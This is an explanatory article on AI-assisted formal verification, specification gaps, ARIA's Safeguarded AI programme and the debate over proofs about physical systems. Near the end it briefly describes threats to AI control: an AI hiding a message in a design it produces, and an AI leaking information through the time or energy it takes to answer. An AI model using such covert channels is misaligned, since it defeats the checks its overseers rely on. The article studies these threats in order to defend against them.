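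That is a useful guarantee for every possible input, but it leaves a lot out. The theorem doesn't require the output to be smaller than the input, so a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged would satisfy it if the decompressor did the same. The output also doesn't have to follow the format that other programs expect. Nor does the theorem cover what the decompressor does with a corrupt or malicious file, which is a serious concern for software that opens files from strangers. The tests may cover some of this, but only for the cases they include. The talk doesn't give the size of the Lean version or the amount of human labour involved.

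The same talk gives labour figures for another project. Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for smart contracts. A borrow checker is the part of a compiler that prevents unsafe sharing of data. Anthropic's Claude did the routine proofs and repairs, but Sergey still had to devise the new proof strategies himself. The project took 27 working days and produced 39,000 lines of Lean. The estimate without AI was five to six months, which implies that AI made the work about four times as fast, but nobody did the project without AI to check that estimate.

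### The specification gap

The zlib theorem is an example of a specification that is true and useful but incomplete. Sorting shows the problem more simply. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order. This program meets it:

```lean
def sort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem sort_ordered (xs : List Nat) : (sort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) :=
  List.Pairwise.nil
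```

The program ignores its input and returns an empty list. The theorem requires only that each number in the output be no larger than any that follow it. An empty list satisfies this because it contains no numbers, so Lean correctly accepts the proof. To exclude this program, the specification must also require the output to contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times, since otherwise a program could still drop duplicates.

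Bursuc and colleagues found mistakes like this when they inspected a random sample of successful solutions from their benchmark by hand. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that AI had translated badly from another language. Their scripts could stop a model from altering a specification but couldn't detect one that was too weak from the start.

Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that this is now the main obstacle to reliable AI-written software. A test or a proof can check code against a specification, but only the user knows whether the specification is right. In one of his examples, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every output element to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty output always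 satisfies it, as in the sorting example.

An automatic test found that error. It starts with examples of correct inputs and outputs. A good specification should accept each correct output and reject altered versions of it. For sorting, the input [3, 1, 2] should give [1, 2, 3]. If the specification also accepts an empty list for that input, it is too weak. Testers can run this test before anyone writes the program. *AxDafny* checks later, by running the verified programs on the original competition tests.

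Lahiri also proposes asking users directly, but only where their answers matter most. His group's system TiCoder generates several candidate programs, finds inputs for which their outputs differ and has the user pick the right output. In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. For some specialised jobs, the specification language can be restricted enough that the program can be generated from the specification alone. Microsoft researchers used this approach to produce verified parsers for 20 network formats from the formats' written standards.

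These remedies work best for small functions with clear inputs and outputs. Lahiri lists seven open problems, including how to specify programs that run many tasks at once and how to specify a change to existing code. Altered examples can expose a weak rule about ordinary inputs but are less likely to reveal a requirement that nobody considered, such as how zlib should treat a malicious file.

### What still has to be trusted

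Even with a complete specification, a verified program can fail if something outside the proof is faulty. The trusted computing base is everything that must work for the proof to hold in practice. It usually includes the proof checker, the compiler and the hardware.

Lean's checker is the best protected of these because programmers have written independent kernels for it in C++, Rust and Lean itself. Anyone can submit another to a public "arena" that hosts them. Agreement between kernels makes an error less likely, but their programmers could still share a misunderstanding of Lean's rules. Dafny's users have to trust much more software, including its solver, so Dafny's higher benchmark scores come with a weaker guarantee.

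The kernel checks proofs, but it doesn't run the program. A program written in Lean normally goes through Lean's compiler and depends on its runtime, which manages memory while the program runs. A memory error in the runtime could crash a program even if its proof is correct. Some projects avoid the compiler but then have to trust something else. SampCert, a verified privacy library that Amazon uses, has its own tool for turning Lean into deployable code. The Runtime Verification project has to trust the translators from Rust to Lean. Klaus and colleagues cite an independent analysis which found that one of these translators, Hax, misrepresents some kinds of Rust code, and they used Hax only on simple functions where they consider it reliable.

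CompCert, a C compiler, offers the best evidence of where bugs survive. According to Fisher and colleagues, a team led by John Regehr tested C compilers with random programs and reported 325 bugs in 2011. A few were in CompCert, but only in a part that was not yet verified and in its model of the hardware. CompCert's verified middle stage had none of the bugs that the team found in that stage of every other compiler, even after six years of processor time spent on testing.

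The natural response is to extend the proof to lower layers of the system. The seL4 team did this by showing that the compiled program preserves the meaning of the C code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. ARIA wants proofs to extend further, through the processor's instruction set to the design of the chip. Its call also lists the proof infrastructure as a possible target. Specification is again a major difficulty. Manuals usually describe instruction sets in hundreds of pages of prose, and people discover ambiguities when two chips behave differently.

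### ARIA's field test

ARIA's £20 million funding call, part of its turn to software for quicker feedback, was designed to test the programme's whole approach in practice. ARIA planned to fund three to six Blue Teams, at about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, to build and verify security-critical software with AI. The software would have to be good enough for real use. A single Red Team, with £2 million to £3 million in funding, would attack everything the Blue Teams built. No organisation could be part of both a Blue Team and the Red Team.

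The work runs from September 2026 to November 2027 in eight-week cycles, with time for about eight of them. The Blue Teams build for six weeks, the Red Team attacks for one, and in the last week the Blue Teams study the results and agree a new target with ARIA. A Blue Team typically has two to four people and may spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing, so computing could take about half its grant.

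The schedule is extremely ambitious by past standards. At seL4's rate, four people would verify about 160 lines in six weeks. Verifying several thousand lines to a similar standard in that time would be strong evidence that AI has reduced the labour needed for verification.

The attacks should also reveal remaining weaknesses. A successful break-in could expose a gap in the specification, an attack missing from the threat model or a fault in the trusted base. A failed attack will be harder to interpret because the Red Team gets one week per cycle, compared with six weeks per phase in HACMS. It can, however, watch the Blue Teams' work throughout. Attacks through deceived staff, bad configuration or tampered supplies fall outside the "pure cyber" threats that ARIA wants to eliminate. Because the teams choose new targets as they learn what AI can do, their results may also represent the software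 that suits AI provers better than the software that most needs protection.

If the projects started on time, the first cycle ended in late October 2026. ARIA now reviews further Blue Team applications in quarterly batches. In mid-November ARIA still promised on its programme page to announce the successful teams "in the coming months", and it had published no results from the Red Team there.

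## Whether cheap proofs extend to models of the physical world

Someone must describe a power grid or a chemical plant in equations before proving anything about it, because it has no exact text as a program does. The proof covers only the behaviour those equations allow.

### A worked example

Suppose a controller has to keep a tank close to a target temperature. Let x be the deviation from the target in degrees. At each step the controller removes a fifth of the deviation and the surroundings add a disturbance w, so x(next) = 0.8x + w. The tank starts on target, and a deviation of 10 degrees in either direction is dangerous.

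If the tank starts at 0 and |w| never exceeds 1, x always stays between −5 and 5, because whenever |x| is at most 5, the next value is at most 0.8 × 5 + 1 = 5 in size. Here is the same argument in Lean, with 0.8 written as 4/5.

```lean
theorem stays_safe (x w : ℕ → ℝ) (start : x 0 = 0)
    (step : ∀ t, x (t + 1) = 4 / 5 * x t + w t)
    (small : ∀ t, |w t| ≤ 1) : ∀ t, |x t| ≤ 5 := by
  intro t
  induction t with
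  | zero => simp [start]
  | succ t ih =>
    have h := abs_le.mp (small t)
    have k := abs_le.mp ih
    rw [step]
    exact abs_le.mpr ⟨by linarith [h.1, k.1], by linarith [h.2, k.2]⟩
```

The assumptions `start`, `step` and `small` are the world model. Today's AI provers should find a proof like this easily, but they can't check whether `small` is true of the tank.

If a heatwave makes the disturbance 2.5 at every step, x climbs to 2.5, 4.5 and 6.1, and passes 10 at the eighth step. The theorem is still valid and Lean would still accept its proof, because the theorem covers only disturbances of at most 1.

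A more cautious engineer could have allowed for disturbances of up to 2. The same reasoning then shows that x can get close to 10 but never reach it. Allowing for larger disturbances makes a theorem more likely to apply to the real system, but if the engineer allows for anything above 2, no proof exists because the tank could become dangerous.

Often people can't put a firm limit on a disturbance but know roughly how it varies. Suppose the disturbances are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The function V = x² then serves as a certificate. Its average value after one step is 0.64x² + 1, so V rises by at most 1 per step on average. A deviation of 10 corresponds to V = 100, and a standard inequality for such random processes limits the chance of reaching it within ten steps to 10/100, or 10%.

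This bound is very loose for ordinary disturbances. If they follow a bell curve, the true chance is below one in ten million, but the certificate has to hold for every distribution with that mean and variance, including those with rare, enormous shocks. The certificate also assumes that the disturbances are independent. If a single shock persisted through all ten steps, each disturbance could still have mean 0 and variance 1, but the chance of reaching 10 could be almost 20%. Real weather does persist, so this assumption would need as much checking as the limit of 1 did.

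### Certificates that AI can learn

V is a simple relative of a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls as a system settles down, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. Anyone can check V by hand, but finding such a function for a large system is difficult. In her thesis of May 2026, Ammann says that an explicit proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be infeasible. She proposes instead to train a second neural network to act as the certificate and have a small, trusted program check it.

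Her reading list includes several demonstrations of this idea. In *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2021), Abate, Ahmed and colleagues train a network on sample points, then use a solver to search the region for points where the network fails as a certificate. Each one becomes a new training example, and the process ends when the solver proves that none remain. *Neural Model Checking* (2024), by Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, applies a similar method to digital chip designs and beats established tools on a set of standard designs. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) train controllers together with certificates that put an upper bound on the probability of failure, and test them in a simulated nine-room building.

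Of these, the chip designs are closest to industrial use, but a chip design is an exact text, like a program. The other two studies deal with continuous motion and chance, but in systems far smaller than a power grid.

A learned certificate for a large system may take a lot of computation to check as well as to find. The time Lean's kernel takes to check a proof depends roughly on the proof's length. A certificate for a continuous system has to hold at every point of a region, and one common method divides the region into small cells and checks each one. With 100 divisions per variable, a system with two variables needs 10,000 cells and one with ten needs 10²⁰. ARIA's premise that proofs are hard to find and easy to check is therefore weaker here than in mathematics.

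The usual remedy is to certify small parts and combine the results, which engineers call assume-guarantee reasoning. Suppose two tanks each pass on a tenth of their deviation to the other. If x and y are the deviations, then x(next) = 0.8x + 0.1y + w, where w covers other disturbances of at most 0.5 in size, and y follows the same rule with x and y swapped. If y stays within 5, so does x, because the next x is at most 4 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 5 in size. The same argument for y assumes that x stays within 5. Both guarantees hold because each relies on the other only at the previous step, and both tanks start at 0.

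If each tank instead passes on three tenths of its deviation, the combined system is unstable. Either tank alone would lose a fifth of its deviation at each step, but when both deviate equally, the deviation grows by a tenth. Correct certificates for the separate parts therefore do not prove that the whole is stable unless they also cover the connection. Capucci and Myers address this problem for Lyapunov functions in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026), which is also on Ammann's list.

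Much of the theory for more realistic systems is unfinished. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda from October 2026, endorses the principle that a certificate and an independent checker should establish a guarantee, whatever AI proposed it. But it lists combining evidence from different components as an open challenge, especially when a component has only some probability of perceiving its surroundings correctly, or when engineers update it.

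### Dalrymple's case for extension

Dalrymple made his fullest recent case in *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution. His interviewer, Nathan Labenz, worried that a world model only moves the uncertainty from the AI to the model. Dalrymple replied that people mistake a world model for a simulator. Nobody can forecast the weather 15 years ahead, but a model might still support a proof that the probability of three hurricanes at once is below 1%. The tank theorem similarly puts a bound on the temperature without predicting it.

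Dalrymple also argued that people can audit the assumptions even when they can't follow the proof. Scientific laws tend to be short, while good engineering designs, such as a graphics chip with billions of components, are too complicated for anyone to grasp. A superhuman AI might produce a design and a proof that nobody can understand, but the proof would rest on laws that scientists could read. He thinks existing science is adequate at the scale of human infrastructure. Turning it into an audited model would take thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists, with AI assistance.

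This argument is strongest for general laws. A model of a particular power grid also needs data on the grid's layout, the condition of its equipment and the habits of its customers, none of which follows from physics. In the tank example, physics explains why heat flows, but someone has to measure the tank to get the 0.8 and the limit on w.

Dalrymple allows neural networks to take part in the reasoning. The equations for fluid flow are short but very hard to solve. If a network proposes a solution, a checker can substitute it into the equations and measure how closely it satisfies them. A solution that nearly satisfies the equations is not always close to the true one. For the tank, where deviations shrink at each step, a proposed temperature record that violates the equation by at most 0.01 per step can never be more than 0.05 from the true record. If deviations instead grew by 20% per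 step, the same violations could add up to an error of more than 450 after 50 steps. The checker therefore also needs a proof that errors do not grow, which cannot be given for chaotic systems because their errors do grow.

For the most dangerous AI systems, Dalrymple would accept only answers that are provably unique. A request for a face mask would specify its cost, weight and efficiency, followed by perhaps 50 tiebreakers, such as the smoothest possible shape, until only one design qualified. An AI that had to submit that design or nothing could not hide a message in it. Dalrymple estimates that tasks of this kind generate 5% to 12% of GDP, but there is no published calculation behind the figure, and somebody would still have to write all the specifications.

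Dalrymple argues that proofs could make a useful share of tasks safe. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, go further in their 2023 paper *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI*, where AGI means AI that matches people at most tasks. They argue that nothing except proofs will work against a powerful AI, because it would find any weakness that a proof had not excluded. Their examples include DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens and AI chips that provably work only in permitted places. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark says that it should be illegal to build AGI without at least quantitative safety bounds, and compares this with the rules for selling medicines. Even if only proofs would work, it doesn't follow that the proofs are possible.

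### Dickson's objections and Ammann's replies

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs of how a system will behave in the physical world are not possible in the near term. He points out that nobody sells a proof that a drone could never hurt anyone, though one would be worth a great deal of money. NASA's engineers used formal methods to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of it.

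One could reply that such proofs are rare because they used to take so much work, and that AI has now made proof search much easier. Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with theorem proving, but said that the greatest difficulties come earlier, in modelling and specification. He and Ammann disagree mainly about those difficulties. Ammann answered him and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). "Guaranteed Safe AI" refers to a family of proposals, including Safeguarded AI, that combine a world model, a specification and a verifier.

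Dickson argues that a precise physical model needs measurements of the system's starting state that nobody can collect. Google spent years mapping one millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Ammann replies that a model need not be precise to support a true conclusion. For example, it can put a temperature below 50 without giving the exact value. She wants models that deliberately include every behaviour the real system might show, and some that it can't. The tank proof has this form, since it holds for any sequence of disturbances up to 1. It would also work for any starting deviation up to 5, so nobody would have to measure the starting temperature exactly.

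Ammann is right that exact data is unnecessary, but someone still has to establish that the limits are wide enough. As the tank example shows, they also can't be so wide that the desired conclusion becomes false.

Dickson says a model would have to simulate a human body for years to determine whether a new virus is harmful. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and the leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell with 2 billion atoms. Ammann suggests a much narrower test. A checker would compare each protein that the virus encodes with each protein on the surface of human cells, and determine whether the pair could let the virus in. If no pair could, the virus couldn't infect a person. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which she accepts for the sake of caution.

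This answers the claim that only a whole-body simulation would be enough, but the test is still beyond current science, as Ammann says herself. The test also covers only one route to harm, while Dickson's examples include DNA that someone inserts directly into human cells. In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro avoids the biology by proposing that the synthesiser make only sequences on a list approved by a safety board. Checking a list is an ordinary software problem, but the board then has to judge what is safe without a proof.

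Ammann largely agrees with Dickson about modelling people. She doesn't think the approach suits chatbots, chaotic systems or problems that depend on what individuals do. She recommends it for subjects that scientists already understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains. That excludes disinformation, one of Dickson's main examples.

**The strength of the guarantee.** Dickson says supporters promise a failure rate of zero. Ammann and Martinez Suñe, who replied to Dickson directly, reject this because a specification can set an acceptable probability of harm. They are right about the proposal, and the 10% bound for the tank is a probabilistic guarantee. But Dickson's deeper objection also applies to probabilistic guarantees, since the 10% bound depends on assumptions about the disturbances.

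He also expects any guarantee to hold only for a short time. Ammann answers that a short time can be enough if a simpler backup controller is ready to take over. The verifier then only has to show that the system will stay in a state from which the backup can rescue it. Like Dalrymple, she would use a monitor to detect departures from the model. In the heatwave, the monitor would detect a disturbance of 2.5 at the first step, seven steps before the danger. A backup that removed half of the deviation at each step would then keep x below 5.

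Even a perfect proof about a DNA synthesiser does not show that the physical machine matches the one in the proof. The machine could have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door, so Dickson expects users would need continual physical inspections. Ammann proposes combining tamper-resistant hardware with cryptographic signatures that tie a proof to a particular system. A signature can show that nobody has swapped the software or the certificate, but it can't detect a worn valve. Her 2026 thesis still lists this problem among the programme's open challenges.

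Dickson thought that by the time AI was good enough at modelling to help, it would already be too dangerous for the help to matter. Ammann expected assistants that suggest parts of a model and look for surprising consequences, much as AI already helps programmers. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) gives her some support. In its experiment, AI agents built explicit models of all 25 public games in ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test in which players must work out the rules for themselves, and wrote Lean proofs about the models. This is closer to science than proving a given theorem, because the agents had to infer the model from what they saw. But the games run on exact rules that programmers wrote, so the experiment doesn't test modelling of a system like a power grid, which has faults and wear that nobody designed.

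Ammann's post was also a reply to *Formal Verification is Overrated* by Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who likes formal verification but thinks that many papers claim too much for it. In the comments, Hatfield-Dodds called the agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration project. He dismissed the idea that cautious models could be both true and useful, and said that monitoring would be pointless if there were a guarantee. The tank example answers the last point, because its guarantee is conditional and a monitor can check the condition. His request for a demonstration is harder to answer with an argument. ARIA might have met it through the second round of cyber-physical projects, but it later dropped that round.

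Other commenters questioned accepting only unique answers, which Ammann had also described. One noted that an AI could still pass on information through the time or energy it took to answer. Another asked what fraction of economically valuable work would qualify. Dalrymple's figure of 5% to 12% is the first numerical answer to that question from the programme's side.

### Kolm and the theory of modelling

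Although Lean can express the tank theorem, the programme decided to build its own proof system, Kolm. In his interview, Dalrymple describes Kolm as more of a database than a proof assistant. Like Ammann, he wants many AI agents to work together on very large proofs, which Kolm would check piece by piece as the agents build them.

In her thesis, Ammann argues that existing tools fall short because people write Lean proofs in text files, which ordinary version control compares line by line. She wants to store programs, models and proofs as structured objects in a database, so that when two agents make conflicting changes, the system can identify the requirement they violate. Each agent would work on its own copy of the database, and the system could add a new fact without rechecking everything else. The database would also keep certificates beside the models they apply to, along with counterexamples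 to earlier attempts.

Kolm is to exchange proofs with Lean in both directions. Lean users could call Kolm as a tactic. If Kolm returns a complete proof, Lean's kernel can check it like the output of `omega`, so nobody has to trust Kolm. In the other direction, Kolm would import theorems and accept them because Lean had already checked them. This would give Kolm access to mathlib, but it would also add Lean's kernel and the translation between the two languages to Kolm's trusted computing base. If the two systems defined a real number or a probability differently, a correct Lean theorem could become a false one in Kolm. In July 2026 Kolm was on GitHub at a very early stage.

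Kolm also needs the common modelling language that ARIA's theory teams have been developing. Ammann wants it to cover both chance and "Knightian" uncertainty, where the odds are unknown. For example, one version of the tank sets only a limit of 1 on the disturbance, which gives no information about the odds, while the other sets a mean and variance, which give partial information.

The published basis for this language is *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (Libkind and Myers, 2025). It describes systems by their interfaces and the ways those interfaces can connect, so that the same rules of combination apply to very different kinds of model. One example is the Moore machine, which updates its state in response to an input and produces an output from that state. The tank is a simple Moore machine, with w as the input and x as both state and output, and joining two tanks is the kind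 of connection the theory describes. *Twisted double functors and loosely discrete opfibrations* (2026) develops the underlying mathematics further. One commenter on *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025), a post on a category theory blog, said that much of the project puts existing ideas together and that the main innovation is "doing all of it at once".

The promised dissertation-length definition was to run to about 300 pages. The mathematician John Baez, whose work contributed to the project, reported in Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025) that Myers, Libkind, Capucci, Brown and others were to write it by September 2026. He also reported that the programme had dropped all but a few of the theory teams from the main project and left the dropped teams free to pursue their own ideas. In July Dalrymple still expected publication in September, but the document does not appear to be public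 as of early December. He also said in July that the modelling work was "all theory for now" and that useful tools would be ready at the end of 2027. The programme and its funding end then too, so even if the tools arrive on time, ARIA will have little opportunity to try them on a physical system.
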